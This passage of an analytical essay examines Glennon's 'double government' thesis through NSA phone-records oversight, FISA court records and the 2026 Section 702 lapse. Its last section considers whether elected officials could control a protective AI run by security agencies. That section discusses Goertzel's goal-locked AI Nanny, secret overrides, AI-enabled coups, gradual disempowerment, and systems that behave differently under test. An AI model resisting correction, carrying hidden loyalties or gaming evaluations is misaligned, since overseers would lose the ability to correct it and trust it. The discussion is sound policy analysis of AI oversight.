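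It is also hard to tell from Trump's two terms how much removing officials changed policy. He returned with more experience, a more obedient party in Congress, and four years of planning by his supporters, any of which could have changed policy even if every official had stayed. The dismissals also required a president willing to accept the conflict they would cause, so their effect is hard to separate from the effect of having such a president.

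Glennon had predicted some of this. In February 2017, he told the journalist Jefferson Morley that it was "only a matter of time" before Trump took control of the agencies (Morley 2017). He expected Trump to divide the agencies, support the factions willing to help him, and let them defeat the rest. Trump would then have to declare victory and defend the agencies, because he depended on their information, and the "deep state" would become his open partner in government.

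Trump spent most of his first term quarrelling with the intelligence agencies, so the prediction was wrong about the timing, but it looks more accurate now. In October 2025 Trump publicly confirmed that he had authorised covert CIA action in Venezuela, and in January 2026 American special forces captured the country's president, Nicolás Maduro. The agencies were working openly for a president they had recently distrusted. Glennon saw such cooperation as a danger, but it is not double government as he defined it, because the elected leader appears to be making the decisions.

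### Whether the network grows back

Glennon's defenders can reply that it is too early to tell. The new officials still have secrets and will still get more blame for an attack than for an unnecessary programme. In WBEZ's *Deep State*, Glennon says the country has "drifted" into its divided system, and another guest compares the agencies to corporations that follow their own course whatever the shareholders want. If nobody planned the network, removing its members will not stop it from forming again.

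Chertoff and Bulman-Pozen (2025), in *The Administrative State's Second Face*, argue that the Supreme Court has restricted the agencies that regulate business and pay benefits, while continuing to defer to those that use force and surveillance. A security agency keeps that deference when its leaders are replaced.

But the dismissals have changed one incentive. The official Glennon describes fears an inquiry after an attack. An analyst who has watched Kruse lose his job also has to fear telling the president that a bombing raid did less damage than he claimed. The inquiry may never happen and would probably be years away, while the president can dismiss the analyst this week. Officials in a network formed under those conditions would still have reason to exaggerate threats the president cares about, but they would be much less likely to tell him he was wrong.

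A replacement staff would also take time to become as skilled as the old one. Julia Curlee, a former intelligence briefer to the vice-president who lost her place in the National Security Council cuts, told Lawfare that it takes 20 years to produce an analyst with 20 years' experience. She expected the damage to last a generation. She had a personal reason to be angry, but her point about experience is hard to dispute. New officials can learn to avoid blame within months, but they need much longer to learn how another country's army works.

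Officials who frustrate a president by slowing him down can also protect his policies in court. *The Trump Administration and the Breakdown of Intra-Executive Legal Process* examined three policies from Trump's first year that skipped the usual review by government lawyers. The administration made avoidable legal mistakes, and judges became less willing to accept its claims about national security.

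The next president from the other party will be a better test of whether the network has re-formed. If that president keeps most of Trump's policies and officials, Glennon's account will look stronger. A new round of dismissals, followed by large changes in policy, would suggest that permanent officials no longer keep their jobs when administrations change. The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2017 that the president after Trump would have a massive job rebuilding the bureaucracy, and that resistance might by then have become normal. A president might be tempted to rebuild with loyalists instead. If the 50,000 jobs in the new category began to change hands like those of political appointees, elections would have more influence over security policy, but fewer of the officials carrying it out would remember which policies had already failed.

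## Whether Congress, courts and internal watchdogs can change secret policy

The NSA collected the records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk under George W. Bush and kept doing so under Barack Obama until Congress ended the programme in June 2015. By then judges on a secret court, congressional committees, reporters, ordinary courts and two review panels had all dealt with it, so its history is a good test of what each can do about a policy the public does not know exists.

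### Seven years of secret approval

In October 2001 the NSA began collecting phone records on President Bush's authority alone. The records listed which numbers had called each other, when, and for how long, but not what anyone said. In May 2006 the government got approval for the collection from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The court has eleven judges, meets in private, and at that time heard only the government's lawyers. The Chief Justice picks its members from sitting federal judges, and nobody has to confirm his choices.

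The government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records that were "relevant" to an investigation. Its lawyers argued that everybody's call records were relevant, because analysts could not find a terrorist's unknown contacts without searching a complete set. The court agreed and renewed its order about every 90 days. It did not write a full explanation of why the law allowed this until August 2013, after the programme had become public.

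The judges allowed analysts to search only for numbers that they had reasonable grounds to connect with terrorism. In early 2009 the government admitted that the NSA had been breaking this rule from the start. Every day the agency had compared new records with a list of almost 18,000 numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which met the standard. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the rule had been "so frequently and systemically violated" that it had never worked. For about six months he made the NSA ask the court for permission before most searches.

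Walton changed how the agency ran the programme without help from any journalist. But he learned of the violations almost three years late, from the government itself, and he let the collection continue.

### What Congress knew

Some members of Congress also knew about the programme. Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned to learn of the government's secret interpretation of the Patriot Act, but could not say what it was. Other members could read about the programme in a secure room, but a former Wyden aide quoted by Glennon said they could not bring staff, take notes or consult outside lawyers.

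In March 2013 Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper replied, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden had sent him the question the day before and gave him a chance to correct his answer afterwards. The committee's chairman, Dianne Feinstein, knew the answer was false and said nothing. Clapper later called his answer the "least untruthful" one he could give. Nobody prosecuted him, and he kept his job until Obama left office.

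Wyden could have described the programme on the Senate floor, because the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say there. But he would have risked losing his committee seat, and with it his access to other secrets. Most of his colleagues showed less interest. When officials offered all senators a classified briefing on NSA surveillance after the leak, fewer than half attended.

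### How the programme ended

On 5 June 2013 *The Guardian* published a secret court order, leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that required Verizon to hand over its customers' records every day. Seven weeks later the House of Representatives voted 217 to 205 against a proposal to stop the bulk collection. Clapper, the NSA, the White House and the Republican leadership had worked against the proposal. During the debate, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee spoke of what "we the intelligence community" had missed before September 2001. Glennon took this as a sign that the overseers had joined the people they oversaw.

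Obama appointed a panel to review surveillance, which Glennon dismissed as an arm of Clapper's office. But in December 2013 the panel recommended that the government stop storing the phone records, and said they had not been essential to preventing attacks. One of its five members was Michael Morell, a former acting head of the CIA whom Glennon lists among the holdovers from the Bush administration.

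The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, went further the following month, when a majority of its members concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the collection. The board found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. The only success officials still claimed involved a San Diego taxi driver who had sent about $8,500 to a Somali militant group.

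Obama then limited the searches on his own authority, without a new law. Analysts had been allowed to look three steps out from a suspect, to the suspect's contacts, their contacts and those people's contacts. Obama cut the limit to two steps. If everyone has 100 contacts and none overlap, that reduces the number of people covered from 1,010,100 to 10,100. He had not used his authority to make this cut in his first five years in office.

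The leak also made it possible to challenge the programme in court. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to a different surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their messages. The published Verizon order gave the American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, the proof it needed to sue over the phone records. On 7 May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the programme, because the records of every call in the country could not all be "relevant". The judges did not decide whether the collection was constitutional, and they let it continue while Congress considered what to do.

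Congress had to decide quickly because Section 215 expired on 1 June 2015. The programme's supporters now needed a majority to keep it, whereas in 2013 its opponents had needed one to stop it. The Senate missed the deadline, and the following day Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which left the records with the phone companies. The NSA could get them only by giving the court a specific search term. Bulk collection ended that November.

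In 2018 the NSA deleted hundreds of millions of records collected under the smaller programme because the companies had sent some that it had no right to hold. It stopped using the programme in early 2019. The privacy board later reported that the programme had cost about $100 million in four years and had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have. Congress let the legal authority expire in March 2020.

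### Whether only a leak could have done it

In his January 2014 article, Glennon predicted that legal reform would be futile and called it "legalist band-aids". The USA FREEDOM Act contradicted that prediction. Congress ended a large programme that the agencies had defended, and nobody in the network brought it back.

But the agencies may have been able to do without the programme. The Associated Press reported in 2015 that some NSA officials had wanted to abandon it before the leak because it cost more than it was worth. Clapper endorsed a version of the reform in 2014. So by 2015 the reform did not face the strong, united opposition that Glennon says elected leaders rarely beat.

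The leak was probably necessary. Judges had secretly renewed the programme for seven years, and the House vote, the reviews and the successful lawsuit all came after Snowden. But the NSA ended a similar programme without a leak. In 2011 it stopped collecting Americans' internet records in bulk, seven years after a judge had let the collection resume. Wyden and another senator, Mark Udall, had spent that year pressing the agency for evidence that the collection was useful. Officials said they ended it for operational reasons. Secret oversight can apparently help to end a programme that its managers cannot justify, but ending one they value is much harder.

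### The surveillance court's record

According to Glennon, the surveillance court received 32,093 warrant requests between 1979 and 2011, granted 32,087 and refused eleven. The grants and refusals total five more than the requests. The figures come from a table that a campaign group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, compiled from the Justice Department's annual reports. Those reports don't always match each application to one decision. For 1979 they list 199 applications but 207 orders, and the court may decide a December application the following January. The discrepancy hardly affects his argument, since eleven refusals is about one for every 2,900 requests.

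The bigger problem is that counting refusals leaves out most of what the judges do. The court's staff read a draft of each application and warn the Justice Department if a judge is likely to object, so officials can change or withdraw it. After the Snowden leak, Walton, then the court's chief judge, had these changes counted. Between July and September 2013, the court's questions or decisions led to substantive changes in 24.4 per cent of applications.

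The federal courts have published their own figures since 2015, and these include applications that officials withdrew after hearing a judge's objections. In 2017 the surveillance court handled 1,614 applications and certifications. It granted 1,147 without changes, modified 391, refused part of 50 and refused 26 outright. The older reports show fewer than half as many outright refusals over 33 years, though the new way of counting explains some of the difference.

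The court has also restricted programmes in secret. In October 2011 Judge John Bates found that the NSA was picking up tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year while collecting foreigners' communications. He ruled that the agency's handling of these messages was unconstitutional, and the NSA changed its procedures. Bates complained that the government had now admitted substantially misrepresenting a major programme three times in less than three years.

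A judge who alters a quarter of the applications is clearly reading them, but he may not be able to tell whether they are true. Walton said the court had to rely on the accuracy of what the government told it. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications the court had approved to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. He then examined a sample of 29 other applications. The FBI could not find the supporting files for four, and he found problems in all of the other 25. Glennon is right that the court cannot check the agencies' facts for itself, though he is wrong to treat it as a rubber stamp.

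### The Church Committee and the law of 1978

Congress created the court because of an earlier leak. In December 1974 the reporter Seymour Hersh revealed in the *New York Times* that the CIA had spied inside the United States on opponents of the Vietnam war. President Gerald Ford set up a commission under his vice-president, and the Senate set up its own committee under Frank Church.

Hersh had written about the CIA, but Church's investigators also found that the NSA had kept a watch list of Americans in the civil rights and anti-war movements and intercepted their international messages without warrants. The committee found no evidence of significant foreign control over the dissidents. The NSA stopped collecting telegrams in bulk in May 1975, while Congress was investigating. Documents released decades later showed that it had also listened to Church's overseas calls.

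A leak started this inquiry, but senators with staff and the power to demand documents took it much further. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required the government to get a warrant from a new court before monitoring Americans' communications for intelligence purposes, and as far as anyone knows, four presidents obeyed it.

After September 2001, George W. Bush's officials considered asking Congress to change the surveillance law, decided that it would refuse, and went ahead with warrantless surveillance anyway. The *New York Times* learned of the programme but held the story for more than a year at the administration's request. After the paper published it in December 2005, one of the surveillance court's judges resigned, apparently in protest.

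This time Congress responded by making much of the surveillance legal. In 2008 it added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and Obama, then a senator, voted for the bill. Elected politicians could decide the policy once it was public, but they did not necessarily choose to limit the agencies.

### Section 702 and the lapse of 2026

Under Section 702, the agencies can make American companies hand over the communications of foreigners they believe are abroad, without a warrant for each person. The program has nearly 350,000 targets a year, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). When a target writes to an American, the American's messages enter the database too, and the FBI can search for them by name. Snowden exposed part of this system the same week as the phone records, but Congress renewed Section 702 in 2018 and 2024.

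The main dispute is whether the FBI should need a warrant for such a search. A surveillance court opinion reported more than 278,000 improper searches, including some on protesters, suspects in the Capitol attack and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. In 2024 a proposal to require warrants failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. Officials say warrants would slow urgent investigations. Locke Step replies in the pseudonymous newsletter *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* that investigators could count the errors about Carter Page only because someone had sworn to an application. That is a good argument for better records, but sworn statements did not prevent those errors.

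Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Trump had urged Congress to "KILL FISA" two years earlier, but now wanted an 18-month renewal with no changes. NEPM's *Why Congress is fighting over a central tool of American surveillance* (2026) describes members of Congress who also switched sides after the change of president. Jamie Raskin, a Democrat who had voted for renewal under Biden, campaigned against it, while the Republican Darrell Issa went from opposing renewal to supporting it.

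Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026) describes how the renewal of Section 702 first failed in April. KIOS, Locke Step, and Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* report the later votes.

| Date in 2026 | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April | Five years, with limited reforms | More than a dozen House Republicans blocked it |
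| 17 April | 18 months, with no changes | Failed in the House, with about 20 Republicans against |
| 17 April | Ten days | Passed both chambers |
| 29 April | Three years, with limited reforms and a ban on a government digital currency | Passed the House, 235–191 |
| 30 April | 45 days | Passed the House, 261–111, after the Senate had proposed it |
| 5 June | The House's three-year bill | The Senate refused to take it up, 47–52 |
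| 11 June | Three weeks | Failed in the House, 198–218 |

On 12 June the law had its first meaningful lapse since 2008. Locke Step reports that Democrats had refused any extension unless Trump withdrew Bill Pulte, a housing regulator he had made acting Director of National Intelligence. Nineteen Republicans also voted against the last proposal.

Congress let this law expire, which seems to contradict Glennon's view that its members fear being blamed for an attack, especially since the government says that most items in the president's daily intelligence briefing draw on it. But members risked less blame than it seemed, because the surveillance court approves the programme for a year at a time and had renewed its approval in March. Collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, so a member could vote against the extension without immediately stopping it.

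Some telecommunications companies had indicated before the lapse that they might stop cooperating, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026). In November the new Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the number of communications collected had not fallen substantially. He still wanted a renewal soon, in case companies began refusing to cooperate.

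When the court approved another year of surveillance in March, it objected to search filters that let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the required approvals or records. The public has not been allowed to read the ruling. According to a WIRED report, *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*, the administration's own deadline for reviewing the ruling for release passed on 13 September. Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded an explanation.

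The unlogged searches matter because the FBI has been citing its compliance record as a reason for renewal. Its director, Kash Patel, who wanted major reforms in 2024, now says more than 99 per cent of its searches comply with the rules. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* points out that an audit cannot cover searches that nobody logged. Members of Congress are being asked to judge a programme without seeing the most important criticism of it, much as they were before 2013.

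In November intelligence officials asked Congress to restore Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), and some of the law's supporters wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, notes that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned the administration that it would get a "very different 702" if it waited. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* reports that more than two dozen advocacy groups objected that members would have to accept the surveillance to pass the defence bill. The question was still unsettled as of 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

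Trump's and Patel's changes of mind fit Glennon's account of outsiders who adopt the agencies' position once they are in office. Himes's warning does not fit it, because he expected an election to change a surveillance policy.

### Goldsmith's watchers and Glennon's objection

Jack Goldsmith thinks such checks restrain presidents well. In *Power and Constraint* (2012) he argues that government lawyers, judges, reporters, inspectors general and human rights groups watched the presidents after 2001 more closely than anyone had watched earlier wartime presidents. He credits the press in particular with informing voters, courts and Congress, which then forced changes. He also says nothing important happens in American intelligence without the congressional committees, "or some subset", knowing about it.

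The phone records fit that last claim, but they also show how modest the claim is. Committee members knew about the programme for years but could not discuss it openly, let alone win a vote to end it. Glennon, who worked for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in the early days of the intelligence committees, says his experience there led him to a very different conclusion from Goldsmith's.

Inspectors general have a mixed record. In 2004 the CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, secretly criticised the agency's interrogation programme, and the agency suspended its harshest methods for a time. But a study that Glennon cites found that the CIA's inspectors handled isolated problems better than the largest ones. The public learned about the agency's secret prisons from the *Washington Post*.

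Glennon doubts that putting judges or competing offices inside the agencies, as Katyal had proposed, would work. He asks why officials who have escaped control by Congress and the courts would submit to internal versions of them, and he expects those versions to further conceal who holds real power. When the Justice Department's ethics office began investigating the lawyers who had approved warrantless surveillance, Bush denied its investigators security clearances, and they could not resume until late 2007. FBI reviewers looked at about 150 shootings by agents between 1993 and early 2011 and found every one justified.

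These examples show that officials and presidents can block or weaken an internal check, but not that every such check fails. Obama's panel and the privacy board both used their access to secret information to contradict the agencies. They had no power to stop the programme, but their reports gave members of Congress better information than official assurances. Because the reports came only after the leak, they are better evidence that insiders can help a public debate than that insiders can replace one.

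Outside checks such as reporters and voters can put pressure on politicians, but they need information that the agencies control. Glennon therefore rejects the idea that the press and public opinion can make up for weak courts and a weak Congress. He sees little chance of restoring accountability without a better-informed electorate, although his own account suggests that busy voters have little reason to inform themselves. *When it comes to fighting the 'double state', knowledge is power*, a post on the ACLU of Massachusetts blog Privacy SOS, agrees that only mass demand can check the network.

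The law changed in 2015, although voters had shown little sign of demanding it at the ballot box. A *Time* poll in June 2013 found that 70 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 34 thought Snowden had done a good thing, but voters hardly rewarded his allies in Congress, and Udall lost his Senate seat in 2014. In both 2015 and 2026, a minority of determined legislators could make surveillance laws lapse because the laws had expiry dates. Glennon underestimates expiry dates, which do not require most voters to follow the subject. However, they work only on programmes that depend on a law, and Bush had shown in 2001 that a president might carry on without one.

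### Removing the watchdogs

Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general on 24 January 2025, including those at the Defense and State Departments. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons, and he gave neither. In September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals were unlawful. But she refused to reinstate the inspectors, because Trump could give proper notice and dismiss them again a month later.

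That January Trump also removed the three Democratic members of the privacy board, leaving it with one member and no quorum. Walton, the judge who had disciplined the NSA in 2009, ruled in May that the removals were illegal and ordered two of the members reinstated. An appeals court put the reinstatement order on hold that summer.

These removals support Glennon's doubts about internal checks, but for a different reason than he gave. He expected permanent officials to evade or co-opt their inspectors, whereas an elected president removed these inspectors within a week of taking office. The posts still exist, and a later president could fill them with independent people, but the new inspectors would have the same reason for caution as the analysts who saw Kruse lose his job.

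The dismissals also affected the argument over Section 702. In 2023 the privacy board split three to two over searches for Americans' messages, and the majority recommended that the surveillance court approve each search term. Trump later removed those three members. When the law came up for renewal in 2026, Mondaq's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline For Extending FISA 702 Authorities* (2026) cited a more recent report from the board, which found that the programme "remains highly valuable."

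## Whether elected officials could steer a protective AI run by security agencies

The panels that reviewed the phone records programme could assess how useful the records had been, and they found very little use. Their review would have been harder if an AI system had chosen whom to watch and nobody could explain its choices. The extreme case of this problem is a guardian AI, a highly capable AI system that a society trusts to protect it from catastrophe.

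Nobody has built a guardian AI, and nobody knows whether one can be built safely. A government that built one would probably put its security agencies in charge, since they already have the secrets, the surveillance equipment and the legal powers. Any prediction about whether elected officials could control the system has to be based on how presidents and human officials have treated each other. Software differs from officials in ways that would make control easier for a president in some respects and harder in others.

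### Goertzel's AI Nanny and Bostrom's Panopticon

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a temporary guardian, an "AI Nanny", because he thought technology was making mass destruction steadily cheaper and governments were too slow to prevent it. The AI would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would stop anyone from developing dangerous technologies while researchers learned how to make far more powerful AI safely. Within 200 years, it would hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

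Goertzel wanted the Nanny to have fixed goals and a strong inhibition against changing them. Another inhibition would keep it from doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. This is the most democratic part of his design, but the Nanny would have to estimate what the majority thought, and no legislature could correct it. Goertzel admitted that the idea was "odious" and said the same of government, which he also thought necessary.

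According to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making a Nanny safe would require solving most of the problems of making any superhuman AI safe. If they are right, a Nanny could not give researchers much extra time, because researchers would have to solve most of those problems before switching it on.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) reached a similar idea in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* by asking what would happen if a discovery made it easy for one person to destroy a city. Threats of punishment would not deter everybody, so the police would have to catch each attacker beforehand. He imagined a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears cameras and microphones around the neck. AI software would monitor the recordings and pass anything suspicious to human officers, who could question the wearer or send a drone.

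Bostrom did not recommend building this system, and he warned that it could protect a despotic regime from rebellion. He also warned that a world government strong enough to enforce it everywhere might gradually stop serving the public interest. He considered building the system in advance and leaving it on standby, since a new threat might leave only hours to respond. Somebody would then have to decide when an emergency had begun and when it was over. Hindenburg's emergency decree of 1933 stayed in force until the Nazi regime fell, which is a good reason to worry about the decision to end an emergency.

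### AI in the security agencies today

American security agencies use AI for much narrower work than this. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) reports that Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing video, lets 20 people do what once took 2,000. The Pentagon awarded $800 million in AI contracts in July 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, held a $200 million contract and was the first developer of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) to put its models on classified government networks.

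That contract led to a public fight over terms of use. As National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains, the Pentagon demanded "all lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans at home or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove the company from the government's supply chain. Hegseth formally declared it a supply chain risk the following week.

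Anthropic sued in two courts, which ruled differently because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside the designation under the first statute, which covers only sabotage or subversion by an adversary. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second, which covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but thought the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Other parts of the government can still use Claude.

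On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) lists its four leaders as Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission, the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's research arm. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

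The Super Intelligence Force has no protective AI to run, and Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* describes it as more a coordinator than a regulator. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do. It will also review how the government learns about hacks and other incidents. By Glennon's argument, the people who draft the report would matter more than the four appointees at the top.

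Neither event is a good test of double government. In the Anthropic case, an elected president and his defense secretary defeated a private company, and the department they ran gained more freedom to use AI, so nobody had to choose between the president's wishes and the department's.

### Who writes the objectives

Officials draft many of the orders that presidents sign, so they would probably also draft a protective AI's objectives. Congress might pass a law telling the system to prevent mass killing while respecting privacy. Somebody would still have to decide how much privacy to give up for a given reduction in risk, and that decision would affect the system's behaviour more than the law's wording would. Officials have reason to give up a lot of privacy, because they get the blame for attacks while the public loses the privacy.

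In a system like Goertzel's, which has an explicit list of goals, the balance between privacy and risk could be a number that a congressional committee could read and change. That would give elected officials a kind of control they have never had over a human agency, where nobody can directly see how thousands of officials weigh privacy against risk.

Today's leading models have no such number. Developers train them on huge amounts of text, then on examples and ratings of good behaviour, and this training shapes the model's priorities. In a protective AI built this way, the staff who chose the examples would have decided much of how it weighs privacy against risk, perhaps without noticing. A committee could read the system's written instructions and still not know what it would do.

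As the Anthropic dispute shows, a private supplier can also build in limits that no elected official asked for, and the Pentagon reasonably objected to that. But the Pentagon's own formula, "all lawful use", is only as strict as the government's reading of the law, which for years allowed the bulk collection of phone records. Under that formula, whoever interprets the law in secret has a good deal of influence over the AI's objectives.

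### Who frames the options

If a president wanted more choices than the military offered, as Obama did over Afghanistan, an AI system could draft twenty plans overnight, including some that no general would want to propose. If security officials control presidents mainly by limiting the options they present, such a system should weaken that control.

However, the operators would still decide what to ask the system and what intelligence to give it. If they told it to assume that any withdrawal must keep the risk of attack below a certain level, all twenty plans might involve staying. The president would see a range of plans without knowing what the assumption had ruled out. Detailed forecasts could also make the two ridiculous options in Kissinger's old trick look more respectable.

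A bigger change is that some decisions would be made and carried out before anyone could present elected officials with a choice. Rozenshtein imagines a foreign AI probing the American power grid at 3:47 a.m. The military's system detects it in 30 milliseconds, chooses a counterattack under rules that officials approved earlier, and disables the other country's air defences within three minutes. An officer learns of the attack at 3:51, and the president is told at breakfast.

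In this story the president's real chance to choose came months earlier, when somebody asked her to approve the rules. Officials who draft standing rules for a fast system would influence every operation the rules covered, rather than the single operation covered by a covert action order. The president could insist on approving each attack herself, but her advisers would tell her, perhaps correctly, that the delay would leave the country defenceless.

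### Who has access

Secrecy lets security officials dismiss outside critics as uninformed, and it would give them the same advantage with a protective AI. Only people with clearances could question it. Senators who had never seen it work could do little more than repeat what the agency told them.

An agency cannot lend Congress a thousand analysts, but it could share access to an AI model by installing a second copy on a committee's own computers. Members could then question it without the agency choosing the answers. The technical work would be comparatively simple, and the main obstacle would be the classification rules that kept senators' staff away from the phone records programme.

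AI also reduces the number of people who know what an agency is doing. If 20 people can do the work of 2,000, then 1,980 fewer people could object, resign or tell a reporter. A protective AI with a tiny staff might never have a leaker like Edward Snowden, and a president would have fewer officials to warn her about abuses.

### Who can change or stop it

Goertzel designed the Nanny to resist changes to its goals so that nobody could corrupt it, but this would also stop an elected government from correcting it. When someone asked him what would happen if people noticed a fatal flaw soon after starting it, he answered only "Oops." The Nanny would hand over control after 200 years, much as a surveillance law expires on a set date, but 200 years is about 50 presidential terms.

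Goertzel also considered whether the builders might add a secret override that made the Nanny obey only them. He argued that they would be afraid to, because anyone who suspected them might capture and torture them for the password. This is not very reassuring if the builder is a security agency, which has guards and is good at keeping secrets. He also recommended building the Nanny through an open, international and democratic process, which would help more but is hard to imagine inside a classified programme.

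Security programmes are already hard to shrink because officials fear blame, and a system said to prevent the end of civilisation would be harder to shrink than any of them. If nobody could safely undo a mistake, that would also be a strong form of what Glennon calls irreversibility.

The government still has the technical ability to stop using an AI product it has adopted. The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and it had begun taking Claude out of its workflows well before the appeals court ruled. This was possible because other companies sell similar models and people still know how to do the work. If a protective AI ran for 20 years, the people who did its job by hand would have retired. The president would still have the legal power to stop it but might have nothing to replace it with.

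### Who can check the results

Ashley Deeks's *The Double Black Box* (2025) gives the best-known account of why AI makes security policy harder to check. The outer box is the secrecy that already surrounds national security, and the inner box is the AI system, whose reasoning even its designers may be unable to explain. A judge whose security clearance gets her through the outer box may still find that nobody can tell her why the system chose a particular person.

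Security officials can already learn little from a year without incidents about whether a programme works, and they would have the same problem on a larger scale with a protective AI. Its operators could claim success every year that no catastrophe occurred.

But the inner box is in some ways easier to examine than a human mind. An inspector could run the same file through a copy of an AI model a thousand times, changing only the person's religion or political party, and see whether the results differ, whereas she cannot ask an official to forget a case and decide it again with one fact changed. Software can also record each step it takes, while officials forget things and protect their colleagues. A very capable system might recognise a test and behave differently, but such tests would still give an inspector far more information than the surveillance court had when it relied on the FBI's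 honesty about Carter Page.

### Who might end up in control

These possibilities could combine in at least three ways.

In one scenario, the president signs the objectives and standing rules and Congress funds the system, but a few operators in the agencies decide what it does. This is Glennon's double government with fewer people in it, and Deeks's two boxes explain how it could last. Deeks's own concern is wider: as Patel (2025) notes in a review, she asks how to hold the whole executive branch accountable for its use of AI. That question covers a president who hides things from Congress as well as officials who hide things from the president.

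The officials who operate the protective AI might also struggle to control policy. Human officials influence policy partly because they understand it better than the president does. If they, like the president, could not explain the AI's choices, they would be defending decisions the AI had effectively made.

In another outcome, an elected leader gives orders that nobody is in a position to refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a leader who wants to seize power normally needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. If AI systems could do those jobs, the leader would need only the systems' obedience. Davidson and his colleagues also warn that someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems, or keep the most powerful ones for a small group.

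Rozenshtein expects something less dramatic. He thinks presidents have never really controlled the executive branch, because one person cannot supervise millions of employees. An AI trained on a president's speeches, orders and posts could check every memo against his wishes, and staff could show him a sample of its decisions to keep it accurate. A president has time for 20 or 30 big issues, but with this system he could in effect have an opinion on everything.

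Goldsmith questioned Rozenshtein about this in Executive Functions' *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Trump had said he would not have wanted the second of two strikes on an alleged drug boat in September 2025, and Goldsmith doubted that a model trained on Trump's record would have predicted this. Rozenshtein thought Trump would have wanted the strike but not the bad publicity, which rather supports Goldsmith's doubt. Rozenshtein also argued that the AI only has to represent the president better than the existing bureaucracy does, especially on minor matters the president never sees. Both thought a modest increase in control was plausible, though Goldsmith doubted that the government was competent enough to build such a system within five years.

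Goldsmith also asked why this would be bad, since voters elect presidents and not bureaucrats. It would solve the problem Glennon describes. But the officials who frustrate a president's lawful policies are often the ones who refuse his unlawful orders, and a system that removed the first kind of resistance could easily remove the second. A president could then create something like Fraenkel's prerogative state without finding enough willing policemen.

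The third possibility is that nobody steers the AI. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, governments would have less reason to listen to citizens. People would hand over decisions one at a time, each for a sensible reason, so no machine would have to seize power. This could happen with a protective AI if its operators approved its recommendations because it was usually right, and presidents relied on the operators' approval.

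The first two outcomes are reasonable extrapolations from the history of human bureaucracies, in which many officials have hidden things from presidents and many rulers have got rid of officials in their way. Bureaucracies also drift in directions nobody chose, but people have always run them and could usually explain what they were doing, so the third outcome depends much more on assumptions about AI itself.

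### A second opinion for the president

AI could also help elected officials against the agencies. Presidents are weak mostly because they have too little time and too few independent sources of information. A president with a capable AI adviser could ask it to read every intelligence report on Afghanistan, list the assumptions that the generals shared, and write the best case for leaving. She could also have it compare reported troop numbers with supply orders, such as the number of meals the Pentagon ships. That check might have made it much harder for James Jeffrey's team to hide soldiers in Syria from the president.

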